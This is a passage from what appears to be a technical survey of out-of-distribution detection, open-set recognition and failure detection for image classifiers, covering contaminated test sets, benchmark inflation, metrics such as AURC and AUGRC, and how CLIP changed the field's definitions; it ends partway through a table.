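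In *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected samples from the popular test sets for ImageNet and found known objects in them. They built a replacement, NINCO, with 5,879 hand-checked images. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) made it possible to see the effect of cleaning. It tested a strong classifier, EVA02-L, with 21 scores and reported the best score for each test set. On eleven popular sets in their original form, the FPR95 ranged from 1.2% to 48.2%, with an unweighted average of 22.6%. On the pooled, cleaned samples from the same sets, it was 12.2%. The mix of images also differs, so cleaning does not explain the whole difference, but contamination had probably made detectors look considerably worse than they were.

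Rozumnyi and colleagues were mainly interested in the opposite error, unknown objects among the images that everyone treats as known. A recent project had relabelled all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, which nearly every ImageNet test uses as its known data. The relabelling left 2,597 images without a class. Two annotators examined each of these with the help of a description by a language model, a reverse image search and pictures from similar classes, and a third joined them when they disagreed. They found that:

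- 655 images show something outside the thousand classes, such as a Denison barb (an aquarium fish) that ImageNet labels as an electric ray;
- 962 do contain an object from one of the thousand classes; and
- 980 are too unclear to decide.

The 655 images are 1.3% of the validation set, so leaving them among the known images has little effect on an average. They are extremely hard to detect as unknown. The best of the 21 scores on EVA02-L still accepted 65.0% of them, compared with 16.9% of the images in NINCO. The margin of error for 655 images is less than four percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap.

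There are two reasons to expect such a result, and the test doesn't separate them. These images were collected in the same way as the known ones, so a detector can't rely on differences in style or source. They are also a selected group, because a person accepted the wrong label for each of them, and more than half show a close relative of the labelled class, such as a different breed. The 65% is therefore a fair estimate for unknown objects that people confuse with known ones, but far too pessimistic for unknown objects in general.

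### Learning the dataset instead of novelty

Clean test sets do not solve the problem that Shafaei and colleagues had pointed to, which was fitting a detector on unknown images from the same source as the test images. Holding back some images for the test does not solve it either, though many researchers thought it did. They might fit a detector on half of the house numbers in SVHN and test it on the other half. The detector could not then succeed by memorising individual pictures, but both halves still came from the same source.

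Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, explain why this isn't enough. A detector may learn only to recognise house numbers, which works perfectly on the other half of SVHN but doesn't help when the next unknown input is a texture or a landscape.

To measure the effect, they test each detector twice on the same images. Suppose the test images are the second half of SVHN. In the usual procedure, the detector is fitted on known images and the first half of SVHN. In the stricter one, it is fitted on known images and every unknown dataset except SVHN. They call the drop in AUROC from the first procedure to the second the inflation, and average it over all the unknown datasets, for six kinds of network trained on CIFAR-100 and eleven trained on ImageNet.

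They also need a starting point that involves no fitting. For each image, they compute its squared distances to the means of all the known classes, in a feature space rescaled as for the Mahalanobis distance. If d₁ is the smallest of these distances and V is their variance, the unfitted score, which is higher for stranger images, is

log d₁ − log V.

A familiar image is close to one class and far from most others, so d₁ is small and V is large. A closely related score, d₁ − αV, has one constant α to tune. The larger fits combine 13 summary measurements or all the features of the network:

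| What is fitted | CIFAR-100, usual test | CIFAR-100, dataset held out | ImageNet, usual test | ImageNet, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.891 | 0.891 |
| One constant, on the designated validation set | 0.807 | 0.807 | 0.894 | 0.894 |
| One constant, on the test dataset's other half | 0.823 | 0.808 | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| Linear, 13 measurements | 0.852 | 0.804 | 0.921 | 0.902 |
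| Linear, all features | 0.945 | 0.747 | 0.989 | 0.917 |

On CIFAR-100, the linear fit on all features has an AUROC of 0.945 in the usual test, but this drops to 0.747 when the whole dataset of unknown images is held out of the fit, which is worse than fitting nothing. The FPR95, the share of unknown images the detector wrongly accepts, rises from 26.2% to 79.8%. On ImageNet, the held-out AUROC of 0.917 is still better than the 0.891 without fitting, but about three quarters of the gain disappears.

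Lee and Kang tested whether the inflation came from ordinary overfitting, with too many parameters for too little data. They fitted larger and larger networks, with up to about 540,000 parameters, to the same 13 measurements, and the inflation grew by only 0.016. The information available to the detector mattered much more than its number of parameters.

They isolated the cause by comparing two detectors. One receives the distances to the known classes in a fixed order, so it can tell which distance belongs to which class. The other receives the same distances sorted by size, so it can't. On CIFAR-100 the inflation was 0.168 for the first detector and 0.068 for the second, and it was larger for the first on every network for both collections. House numbers may all land near a few particular classes, in which case the first detector can easily recognise SVHN by its closeness to those classes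 rather than by its unfamiliarity.

For linear detectors, there is a formula for the size of the effect. Let Δ be the displacement from the average known image to the average image of the test dataset, measured in units of the usual spread, and let θ be the angle between Δ and the average displacement of the other unknown datasets. The loss of separation is

‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ).

Suppose the house numbers lie 3 units away from the known images. A detector fitted on house numbers measures along exactly that direction and gets a separation of 3, or an AUROC of 0.983 if both groups are normally distributed. A detector fitted on other datasets measures along their average direction. If that is 60 degrees off, the separation is 3 × cos 60° = 1.5 and the AUROC is 0.856. If all unknown datasets lay in the same direction, there would be no loss, and we could speak of a direction of novelty. In the experiments,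 this cosine averaged 0.91 for detectors that could not identify the classes and 0.42 for those that could. Over 274 combinations of network and detector input on ImageNet, the loss predicted by the formula correlated with the measured loss at 0.975.

The large losses occur with richer fits, such as detectors that learn to combine many measurements. The common practice by 2026 was to tune one constant on a validation set that the benchmark designates, and Lee and Kang found no inflation there. Their check is imperfect because researchers also report results on the designated sets (OpenImage-O for ImageNet and TinyImageNet for CIFAR-100). But that affects one test set in five or six, and a single constant can't capture much about a dataset. Tuning the constant on the test dataset itself, as the ODIN paper did with its two constants, inflated the AUROC by 0.005 on ImageNet and 0.015 on CIFAR-100.

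Adding more datasets to the fit reduced the inflation but did not remove it, and it was still falling when there were no more datasets to add. Researchers in the neighbouring field of domain generalisation, who train classifiers to stay accurate under covariate shift, already had a name for choosing settings with the help of the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz called it "oracle selection" in 2021 and asked for a disclaimer on any result that relied on it.

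### Unknown objects that the system never finds

The two kinds of test differ in another way in object detection, where a system has to find objects in a picture, draw a box around each and label it. Unlike a classifier, which gives one answer per image, a detector can also fail by drawing no box at all.

OOD tests for object detectors measure how well a score identifies the boxes around unknown objects, among the boxes the system has drawn. Open-set tests also count the unknown objects that the system failed to box. Suppose a street scene dataset has 100 unknown animals, and the system draws boxes around 40 of them and flags 38 of those as unknown. An OOD test would show that it flagged 95% of the unknown objects it boxed, and an open-set test would also count the 60 animals it missed.

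For this reason, *FindMeIfYouCan*, a benchmark from 2025, uses the open-set measures in OOD tests. It reports that the usual test sets, like the ImageNet sets, contained known objects, which broke their own rule. The benchmark uses images cleaned by hand and sorts the unknown objects into near, far and farther groups by how much they resemble the known ones. The systems found near objects more easily than far ones, but more often gave them a known label.

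Far-OOD inputs are the easy case for image classifiers, but for an object detector they are easy only after it has drawn a box around the object. A test that starts from the boxes skips the drawing step, where the detector is most likely to fail.

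## The case for detecting a model's errors instead, 2022 to 2026

A failure detector flags the inputs that a given classifier gets wrong, whatever the cause. Defining the task this way avoids much of the argument over which shifts a detector should flag. A blurry photo of a dog needs no alarm if the classifier still labels it a dog, but it does if the classifier labels it a horse. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) made a detailed case for failure detection in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*.

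Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 inputs. A hundred come from new classes, so any label it gives them is wrong, and it also mislabels 90 of the other 900. A perfect novelty detector flags only the 100 inputs from new classes, so the other 90 errors go through without warning. Jaeger and colleagues call such errors silent failures. A perfect failure detector flags all 190 errors, but an OOD test counts 90 of those flags as false alarms because the inputs belong to known classes.

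This penalty can be severe under the usual measures. If the failure detector ranks the 810 correct inputs first and the 190 errors below them in random order, its AUROC on the OOD test is 0.95, but its FPR95 is about 50%. A threshold that accepts 95% of the known inputs must accept 855 of them, including 45 of the 90 misclassified ones. Because the errors are in random order, it also accepts about half of the new-class inputs.

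### Four fields with the same stated purpose

Jaeger and colleagues found that papers in four fields tend to begin with the same concern, that classifiers fail silently when the data change. One field is OOD detection, and another is misclassification detection, which looks for a classifier's errors, usually on known classes. Selective classification lets a classifier abstain on some inputs so that it errs less on the rest. Predictive uncertainty quantification tries to attach meaningful probabilities to a network's predictions.

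They propose one task for all four. A system consists of a classifier m and a confidence score g, and its output for an input x is

m(x) if g(x) ≥ τ, and no answer otherwise.

The correct answer for x is the failure label, which is 1 if the model's prediction m(x) differs from the true class and 0 if it matches. A good score is high when the label is 0 and low when it is 1. This is the reject option that Chow studied in 1957, and Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge that selective classification already defined the task this way. They addressed their appeal to the other three fields, whose tests they thought had three pitfalls.

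Each field's measures are unsuitable for comparing some of the competing methods. Misclassification researchers usually compute an AUROC between correct and wrong predictions, but some methods retrain the classifier, which changes the set of errors to find. Suppose a classifier makes 10 errors in 100 inputs and a score separates them from the correct predictions with an AUROC of 0.80. If poor retraining adds ten new errors that always get the lowest scores, the AUROC rises to about 0.90, although the classifier is wrong twice as often. Uncertainty researchers' usual measures need class probabilities, so they cannot be used to evaluate methods whose score is a distance or a logit.

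Another pitfall is that researchers leave most causes of failure untested. OOD researchers test only on new classes, and the other three fields test almost entirely on new data of the same kind as the training set. Hardly anyone had tested confidence scores on images from a different hospital or on unfamiliar breeds of a known animal. Jaeger and colleagues also object to calling new classes "near-OOD" when they resemble the known ones, since a corrupted picture of a known class is even nearer to the training data.

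The third pitfall, shown in the example of 1,000 inputs, is that OOD papers aim to prevent classifier errors but grade detectors on a label that does not depend on the classifier. That label is at least clear for new classes, but for covariate shift someone has to decide, for example, how much blur makes an image an outlier.

### Averaging the error rate over thresholds

The measure that Jaeger and colleagues recommend also comes from selective classification. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold lowers the coverage and, if the score is any good, the risk as well. AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, averages the risk over all levels of coverage. With n inputs in order of confidence and eₖ errors among the k most confident, it is approximately

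AURC = (1/n) Σₖ eₖ/k.

Suppose five predictions, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong:

| Inputs accepted | Errors among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.40 |

The average of the last column is 0.197. (Jaeger and colleagues' software joins the points with straight lines, which changes the result for five inputs but hardly matters for thousands.) If the two errors had the lowest confidence, the AURC would be 0.13. It would not be zero, because the system still accepts both errors when the threshold is low enough. Both a better ranking and a more accurate classifier therefore lower the AURC, so a method cannot improve its score by adding easy errors.

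For tests with new classes, Jaeger and colleagues make an exception and remove the known-class inputs that the model misclassified. In the example, this would remove 90 inputs and leave 810 correct inputs and 100 new-class inputs. Keeping the 90 errors would affect the score of a test meant to measure how well new classes are detected. Hendrycks and Gimpel appear to have made the same choice in 2016.

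### No method beat the softmax baseline everywhere

Jaeger and colleagues then compared scores from all four fields on six image collections: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, CAMELYON-17 (medical images from several hospitals), iWildCam (photographs of wild animals) and BREEDS (ImageNet classes grouped into broader ones). The tests included 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths, unseen varieties of known classes, and new classes, some similar to the known ones and some very different.

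Three of the methods train a network to produce its own confidence score, and each came from a different field. ConfidNet, from misclassification detection, adds a component that estimates the probability the classifier gave to the true class. Deep Gamblers, from selective classification, lets the network assign some probability to abstaining. A method by DeVries and Taylor, from OOD detection, learns a confidence value during training. Jaeger and colleagues say that nobody had compared the three before, despite their strong similarities.

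None of the published methods beat the softmax baselines across the range of tests. The baselines were the MSP and a version of it that uses Monte Carlo dropout, averaging the probabilities over 50 runs with random parts of the network switched off. One of the two was best or nearly best on fresh data and under every kind of covariate shift. Scores from OOD detection did best mainly when the new classes looked very different from the known ones.

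Here is the AURC, multiplied by 1,000, for a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) trained on CIFAR-100:

| Test | MSP | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images of known classes | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| Unseen varieties of known classes | 70.0 | 86.1 | 158 |
| Corrupted images | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| New classes, from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 226 | 219 |
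| New classes, house numbers | 456 | 452 | 470 |

The MSP beats the Mahalanobis distance on corrupted images, but the Mahalanobis distance does better when the new classes come from CIFAR-10. An engineer who has read only OOD papers might therefore choose the Mahalanobis distance for a camera whose main problem is dirt on the lens.

The rows have very different scales because every new-class input counts as an error. If a share e of all inputs are errors, even a perfect ranking has an AURC of about e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e). With the number of images in each set, this is roughly 190 for the CIFAR-10 row and 420 for the house numbers. In the CIFAR-10 row, the Mahalanobis distance (219) is therefore about 30 points from perfect and the MSP (238) almost 50, a larger difference than is apparent from the raw scores.

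Jaeger and colleagues confirmed the original finding that ConfidNet separates correct from wrong predictions better than Monte Carlo dropout does on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But dropout averaging also makes the classifier more accurate, and AURC counts both effects. Monte Carlo dropout therefore had the lower AURC on CIFAR-100, at 67.0 against 72.7, and was slightly ahead on CIFAR-10. ConfidNet did do better than either baseline on medical images from unfamiliar hospitals, so the claim applies to the range of tests as a whole, not to every test.

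They also found that rounding may have made the MSP look worse than it is in earlier comparisons that used very confident networks and the usual 32-bit precision. Such networks produce many probabilities so close to 1 that they round to exactly 1, and the score then cannot rank them. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64 bits cut the AURC of the MSP from 3.5 to 0.95.

### A flaw in AURC

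Two years later, the same research group showed in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) that AURC, the metric it had recommended, gives too much weight to a few confident errors.

Suppose a system makes two errors in ten predictions. In one version the errors have the fifth- and sixth-highest confidence, and in another they have the highest and the lowest. Both versions have 80% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.5 for separating correct predictions from wrong ones, but the AURC is 0.15 for the first and 0.30 for the second. In the second version the most confident prediction is wrong, so the error rate is 100% when the system accepts one input, 50% when it accepts two, and so on.

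Traub and colleagues replaced the error rate among accepted inputs with the number of accepted errors as a share of all inputs. The average over all coverages is the AUGRC (the G stands for "generalized"). If a is the classifier's accuracy, and AUROC measures how well the score separates correct from wrong predictions, then

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

Both versions of the ten-prediction system have an AUGRC of 0.10. AUGRC always improves when either accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays the same, which is not true of AURC. On CIFAR-10, one method had a better AURC than another that had both higher accuracy and higher AUROC. A handful of confident errors on ambiguous or wrongly labelled images caused this.

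The new measure changed the top three of 13 methods on five of the six datasets. Some engineers may still prefer the old measure's emphasis on high-confidence errors. If a hospital automates only a system's most confident predictions, it most needs to avoid errors among them. But then it should measure the risk at the coverage it uses, not the average over all coverages.

### What a perfect novelty detector misses

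Engineers who build safety monitors made a similar case. A runtime monitor watches a network in use and discards predictions that look unsafe. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of a network f as the set of inputs it gets right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the true answer. The monitor's task is "out-of-model-scope" detection, which means flagging everything outside D_f. For a classifier this is failure detection under another name. So the campaign to end the confusion of names produced at least one new one.

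Guérin and colleagues describe two ways that even a perfect OOD detector fails. It rejects unusual inputs that the network would have got right, which makes the system less available, and it accepts ordinary inputs that the network gets wrong, which makes the system less safe. To illustrate the first, they doubled the brightness of the test images for a CIFAR-10 classifier with 93.7% accuracy, and it still labelled 80.4% of them correctly. A monitor that rejected every brightened image would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one.

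To measure the second problem, they simulated a perfect detector by using the true labels that mark each image as known or unknown. They ran it on 27 test sets with two networks each. In the 18 cases with new classes, it caught a median of less than 93% of the errors. It missed more errors under covariate shift and adversarial attacks.

Those figures depend heavily on how many unknown inputs a test contains. With 10,000 known images, 630 of them misclassified, and 10,000 unknown ones, a perfect novelty detector catches 94% of the errors. With only 100 unknown images, it catches 14%. Real systems probably receive far fewer unknown inputs than these tests contain, so the problem is probably worse than Guérin and colleagues' figures suggest.

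They also found that the ranking of six monitors differed between the two kinds of test. A monitor meant to describe inputs that the network gets right should be fitted without the training images that the network gets wrong. Removing those images raised the share of errors caught by one simple monitor from 75% to 77% and barely changed the share of its alarms that were justified.

### A label that depends on the model

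Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, kept the old name but redefined the target in the same way. An input is a "model-specific acceptance" if the deployed classifier labels it correctly and a "model-specific rejection" if not. The same cartoon of a dog can therefore be a rejection case for one network and an acceptance case for another.

Averly and Chao's scheme explains the dispute over covariate shift. *Generalized ODIN* had treated shifted images as inputs to flag, while *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argued that a system should classify them and flag only new classes. Averly and Chao show that both positions are special cases of their scheme. The first is right for a classifier that labels every ordinary image correctly and every shifted image incorrectly, and the second for a classifier that labels both kinds correctly. Real classifiers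 fall somewhere between these two cases.

They also changed the FPR95 threshold to accept 95% of the correctly classified known inputs instead of 95% of all known inputs. In the example of 1,000 inputs, this lowers the perfect failure detector's FPR95 from about 50% to zero.

On ImageNet, Averly and Chao found that the best score for detecting new classes was often not the best for detecting errors on known classes. The MSP was often better than newer methods at finding errors, on both ordinary and shifted images. Errors on shifted images were also easier to catch when the classifier was more accurate on such images, so making a network more robust both reduces its errors and makes the remaining ones easier to detect. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) objects that the model-specific view exposes the problems of existing methods without offering a solution. This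 is accurate, since Averly and Chao proposed no new score, but a better test can be useful before any method passes it.

### What the newer scores were detecting

If newer scores beat the MSP on OOD tests but not at finding errors, what were they detecting? *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) introduced a test set to find out. It contains 31,807 images in 637 classes from the larger ImageNet collection, which has the same origin as the usual thousand classes, and leaves out classes that people could confuse with the known ones. The result is a set of new classes with little covariate shift.

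They tested nine scores on 13 networks. On the new test set, the more elaborate scores were hardly better than the MSP even at detecting new classes, and they responded more strongly to covariate shift than to new classes. In one example, zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich left the classifier's answer unchanged, but two recent scores, ViM and ReAct, ranked the picture almost 40% lower.

An OOD test counts the 90 mislabelled inputs as known, so a score can raise its AUROC by ranking them higher, among the correctly labelled ones. The score then detects no more new-class inputs than before and gets worse at finding errors. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky conclude that recent scores had improved on older benchmarks in this way.

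They slightly overstate the agreement among failure-detection studies when they describe them as unanimous that no modern OOD detector beats the MSP. Guérin and colleagues reported that ReAct, which clips a network's largest late-layer activations, helped most clearly when they tested for errors, including when they combined it with the MSP.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, November 2025), a larger comparison, supports the division between errors and new classes. It followed Jaeger and colleagues' procedure with 22 scores and used both AURC and AUGRC. Simple scores based on class probabilities performed best at detecting misclassified inputs, so that part of the earlier result holds under the new measure, but they did not perform best at detecting new classes. With a convolutional network,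 the energy score and the maximum logit were strongest when the new classes were similar to the known ones, and scores based on distances and angles in feature space did better as the classes became less similar. With a vision transformer, the best scores were mostly those that measure how badly a simplified description of the training data fits the new input.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to use this instability to choose a score. They measured how tightly a trained network clusters each class and how well the clusters line up with its final layer, then used these measurements, without any unknown data, to predict a shortlist of good scores. They judged a shortlist by its regret, the gap in AUGRC between its best member and the best score of all. On a second convolutional network, regret was 55% to 80% lower than for the best single fixed score. That comparison overstates the method's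 benefit, because each list held about eight of the 22 scores and an engineer would still have to pick one. Regret was between a third and two thirds lower than for random lists of the same size. The prediction did not carry over well to vision transformers or to ImageNet.

In medical imaging, too, which score performs best depends on the test. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite a study of silent failures in which no score beat the MSP across all causes of error, and an OOD benchmark, OpenMIBOOD, on which feature-based scores did best.

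### The opposite objection

Jaeger and colleagues think that OOD detection has the wrong goal. Li and colleagues argue that the goal is reasonable but a supervised classifier can't achieve it. Feature-based scores measure whether an input produces unusual features, and uncertainty-based scores measure whether the classifier's choice of label is uncertain. Neither measures whether the input comes from another distribution.

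The features of their airplane-cat-truck network, which had an AUROC of 0.537 on dogs, hardly separated dogs from cats. To see whether large networks have the same weakness, Li and colleagues trained an oracle, a linear classifier that separates known from unknown images, on the features of four networks trained on ImageNet. The oracle learned from labelled examples of both groups, which no real detector has. On the harder test sets, it still could not fully separate the two groups on held-out images. Li and colleagues treat the remaining error as irreducible for any method that uses those features. Even with a very large network pretrained on images from the internet, the oracle's AUROC on *ImageNet-OOD* was below 0.95.

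The word "irreducible" is too strong, because a nonlinear method might find a difference that a linear classifier misses. The gap between the oracle and real detectors is more damaging. Li and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis distance to the few directions in feature space that best separated the known images from a particular unknown set, and its AUROC rose by more than 0.10 on average. But the best directions for one set made detection worse on others. Lee and Kang's held-out tests on CIFAR-100 suggest the same. The features often contain the information needed to detect unknown inputs, but an engineer who hasn't seen those inputs doesn't know which directions to use.

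A classifier can be uncertain about familiar images and confident about unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a classifier is reasonably unsure about them even though they are typical of its training data. Common scores separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The classifier was also as confident about unfamiliar pictures of striped textures as about known images, so detection was close to chance.

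Some of these cases should be scored differently if the goal is to detect errors. If a photograph shows a desk and a mug and ImageNet's label is "desk", a classifier that answers "mug" is wrong, and a detector that flags the image is right under a failure test. Li and colleagues also tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Detection based on the model's uncertainty scores accepted over 95% of the examples from another collection, SNLI, which they count as a failure of detection. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so a failure detector should accept the examples that the model labels correctly.

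Li and colleagues also found the usual fixes inadequate. Outlier exposure improved the detection of most new classes, but it cut accuracy on shifted images of known classes by more than ten percentage points. They also added an "unseen" class, with cups and skyscrapers as examples, to a network that classified keyboards and porcupines. The network then recognised bottles and cans as unseen, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

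Another fix is to measure the uncertainty about a network's parameters, for example by training several networks and comparing their predictions. This uncertainty shrinks with more training data, and in Li and colleagues' experiment detection got worse as data was added. With unlimited data on cats and trucks, no uncertainty about the parameters would remain, so it could not be used to detect a dog.

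This objection applies to failure detection too. Labeling a dog as a cat is an error under everyone's definition. If the network's features for dogs and cats are the same, no score computed from them can catch the error, and testing for errors instead of novelty adds no information. Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether a system should cope with a change or flag it. For flagging, they suggest training on many classes, or adding a class for everything else if someone can collect representative examples. They admit that this is often unrealistic, for example in driving.

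### Where errors are the wrong target

Failure detection requires a classifier whose errors can be detected, and Jaeger and colleagues accept that anomaly detection often has no classifier. For example, a factory that photographs carpets to find cuts has no predicted labels to check, so its detector can only be tested against a definition of a normal carpet.

A classifier cannot give the right answer for an input from a new class, so any prediction it makes is wrong. The detector should therefore flag these inputs whether it is meant to find failures or new classes. The new definition matters when people use the flagged inputs afterwards. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky defend the detection of new classes because people use it to collect data and to teach systems new categories. In the example of 1,000 inputs, a perfect failure detector would give someone looking for new categories 190 flagged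 inputs, 90 of which belong to categories the system already has.

A designer may not want to use a model's answer even when it is correct. A ten-class classifier that guesses at unrecognisable images will be right about one time in ten, and flagging those lucky guesses counts as a false alarm in a failure-detection test. Failure detection also leaves out inputs that designers don't want a model to generalise to, which Yang and colleagues' second definition includes. A hospital that has approved a system for one type of scanner may want it to refuse images from another, even if most of its answers would be correct.

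Guérin and colleagues reply that errors are at least well defined and easy to count, since anyone can run the classifier on the labeled test sets. This argument is strong for ordinary classifiers under covariate shift, where nobody has agreed on how much change is too much, but weaker for new classes, where the older definition was already clear. Averly and Chao report ordinary errors, errors on shifted images and accepted new-class inputs separately, so readers can find the figure for the kind of failure a system is meant to prevent.

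## Vision-language and language models change the names again, 2021 to 2026

A researcher who trains a classifier on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes knows that the other four were absent from training. Researchers can't be sure of this with CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million images and captions from the web. Those images almost certainly include trucks, house numbers and most of the other things researchers had used as unknown inputs. If "out of distribution" means "absent from training", very few ordinary photographs are out of distribution for CLIP.

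CLIP is a vision-language model that compares pictures with text. A user types a list of class names, and CLIP picks the name that best matches a picture, with no further training. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, give the definition now in use for such models, under which an input is out of distribution if it belongs to none of the classes the user names. It no longer matters what CLIP was trained on or whether it can recognise the object. A picture of a hamster is out of distribution if the user types "dog, cat, truck", but in distribution if the user adds "hamster".

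The only part of Yang and colleagues' 2021 definition that remains here is the part about inputs that designers don't want a model to generalise to. The result is very close to what Scheirer and colleagues meant by "recognition" in 2013.

### Scoring a photograph against a list of names

CLIP turns the picture and each class name into vectors. Let sₖ be the cosine similarity between the picture's vector and the vector for name k. The usual baseline, called MCM, applies softmax to the similarities and takes the largest result:

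S(x) = maxₖ exp(sₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T).

This is the MSP with similarities in place of activations, and T is a temperature, as in ODIN. Here are four cases with invented similarities and T = 0.01:

| Picture | Class names | Similarities | MCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | dog, cat, truck | 0.28, 0.22, 0.16 | 0.998 |
| Hamster | dog, cat, truck | 0.22, 0.21, 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Hamster | dog, cat, truck, hamster | 0.22, 0.21, 0.17, 0.29 | 0.999 |
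| Scanned invoice | dog, cat, truck | 0.14, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.998 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the system accepts the dog and rejects the hamster until the user adds its name. The invoice matches every name badly, but the system accepts it too because MCM, like the MSP, depends only on the differences between softmax's inputs. A later model, SigLIP, gives each name its own probability, so all can be low at once, but softmax scores such as MCM don't apply to it directly.

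Another remedy is to add names for things the user doesn't want. If the list for the hamster picture also contains "rodent", marked as unwanted and with a similarity of 0.27, that name gets 99% of the probability. The earliest method of this kind used the names of the actual unknown classes, which no real user has. NegLabel instead searches a large vocabulary for words far from the known names, and EOE gets suggestions from a language model. CLIPN trains an extra text network to represent "no". These methods resemble a background class, but with words instead of outside images, and they still depend on guessing what unknown things might appear.

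Miyai and colleagues compared such methods on ImageNet. These are the AUROCs:

| Method | Far-OOD | Near-OOD | ImageNet-20 | ImageNet-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0.907 | 0.689 | 0.974 | 0.743 |
| NegLabel | 0.942 | 0.733 | 0.975 | 0.722 |
| EOE | 0.930 | 0.702 | 0.982 | 0.771 |
| CLIPN | 0.941 | 0.809 | 0.972 | 0.771 |

The rankings are as unstable as they were before CLIP. NegLabel beats MCM on the first three tests and loses to it on the last.

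The tests in the last two columns split ImageNet's own classes into known and unknown, as open-set researchers do. Miyai and colleagues call this "hard" OOD detection, a name based on where the images come from rather than how difficult they are. All four methods do better on the "hard" ImageNet-20 test, which has only 20 known classes, than on the far-OOD test, which has a thousand.

*Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* reports that the text vector for a class's name doesn't quite match the best visual representation of that class. Its method learns a better representation from unlabelled images as they arrive.

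### Which fields survived

Miyai and colleagues also wanted to know what had become of the five older fields. They went through the official pages of leading conferences and journals and counted by hand the papers that use vision-language models on images, judging each by its title and content. The version that appeared in a journal in 2025 covers papers up to April of that year, and its table names:

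| Field | Papers |
|---|---|
| OOD detection | 26 |
| Sensory anomaly detection, mostly industrial inspection | 21 |
| Semantic anomaly detection and novelty detection | 3 |
| Open-set recognition | 1 |
| Outlier detection | 1 |

(Two papers on general-purpose anomaly detectors are in both the second and third rows.)

"Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era" concludes that open-set recognition has merged into hard OOD detection, that industrial anomaly detection is as active as ever, and that the other fields have become inactive.

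Their reasons are mostly practical. One-class novelty detection had little room left to improve, with scores of around 99% on the usual CIFAR and ImageNet tests. Multi-class novelty detection treats all the known classes as one, so it makes no use of CLIP's ability to tell them apart by name. Image researchers had used outlier detection to clean large unlabelled training sets, but adapting CLIP to a new task takes far fewer images, so there is less to clean.

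Industrial inspection kept its old definition because a cut in a carpet is a defect however many carpets the training data contain. CLIP also learned to match objects with their names rather than to judge their condition, so detectors compare a picture with phrases for normal and damaged products. Some defects, such as a metal nut lying upside down, also require a reference picture. Describing defects in advance is fair in inspection because a product can go wrong in a limited number of ways. In OOD detection, Miyai and colleagues rule out writing the unknown classes into the prompt by hand, even if this improves the scores, because anything might appear.

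### Did open-set recognition disappear?

The only open-set paper in the count defines its task exactly as the OOD papers do, which supports the idea that the two fields merged. But a count of papers that use vision-language models can't show that open-set recognition disappeared, because open-set researchers have a good reason to avoid those models. If CLIP's training data contained the "unknown" class, the test no longer measures how a model handles a class it has never seen.

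For this reason, van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026) trained all their networks from scratch in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*. They still treat open-set recognition as a separate task from OOD detection, which they describe as broader because it can include covariate shift. Scheirer and Boult were still publishing on open sets in 2025.

Van den Bergh and colleagues combined five ways of training a classifier with five detection scores. Two of the training methods, outlier exposure and the extended loss of Dhamija and colleagues, did well on small CIFAR tests but could fall below ordinary training on ImageNet. Both tend to give background images shorter feature vectors. If the background images resemble a known class, the vectors of that class shrink as well, and the detector begins to reject it. Training with an ordinary extra class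 for background images avoided the problem. Wang and colleagues had given a different explanation for the failures of outlier exposure, that the background images were too unlike the unknown ones.

So the two fields have merged in work based on CLIP, but open-set recognition continues where people train their own networks. The vocabularies are mixing regardless. *ΔEnergy*, by Zhu, Yang and colleagues, describes detecting "open-set semantic-shifted OOD classes", a phrase that combines words from three traditions. *Towards Open World Detection* proposes "open world detection" as another umbrella term, which includes OOD detection and separating an image's foreground from its background.

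### Seven names for what a model should not answer

For models that answer questions about pictures, such as GPT-4V, Miyai and colleagues say that OOD detection has evolved into "unsolvable problem detection", a task Miyai had helped introduce. But the older name is still in use. In *Vision Also You Need*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) work with a multimodal language model and call their task OOD detection.

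Text has several more names. The table gives a verdict on each, including two parts of unsolvable problem detection:

| Name | What the system should flag | Closest older task | A new problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope intent detection | a request that fits none of the supported tasks | open-set recognition | no |
| Absent answer detection | a multiple-choice question without its correct option | open-set recognition | no |
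| Incompatible visual question detection | a question that doesn't fit the picture | contextual anomaly detection | hardly |
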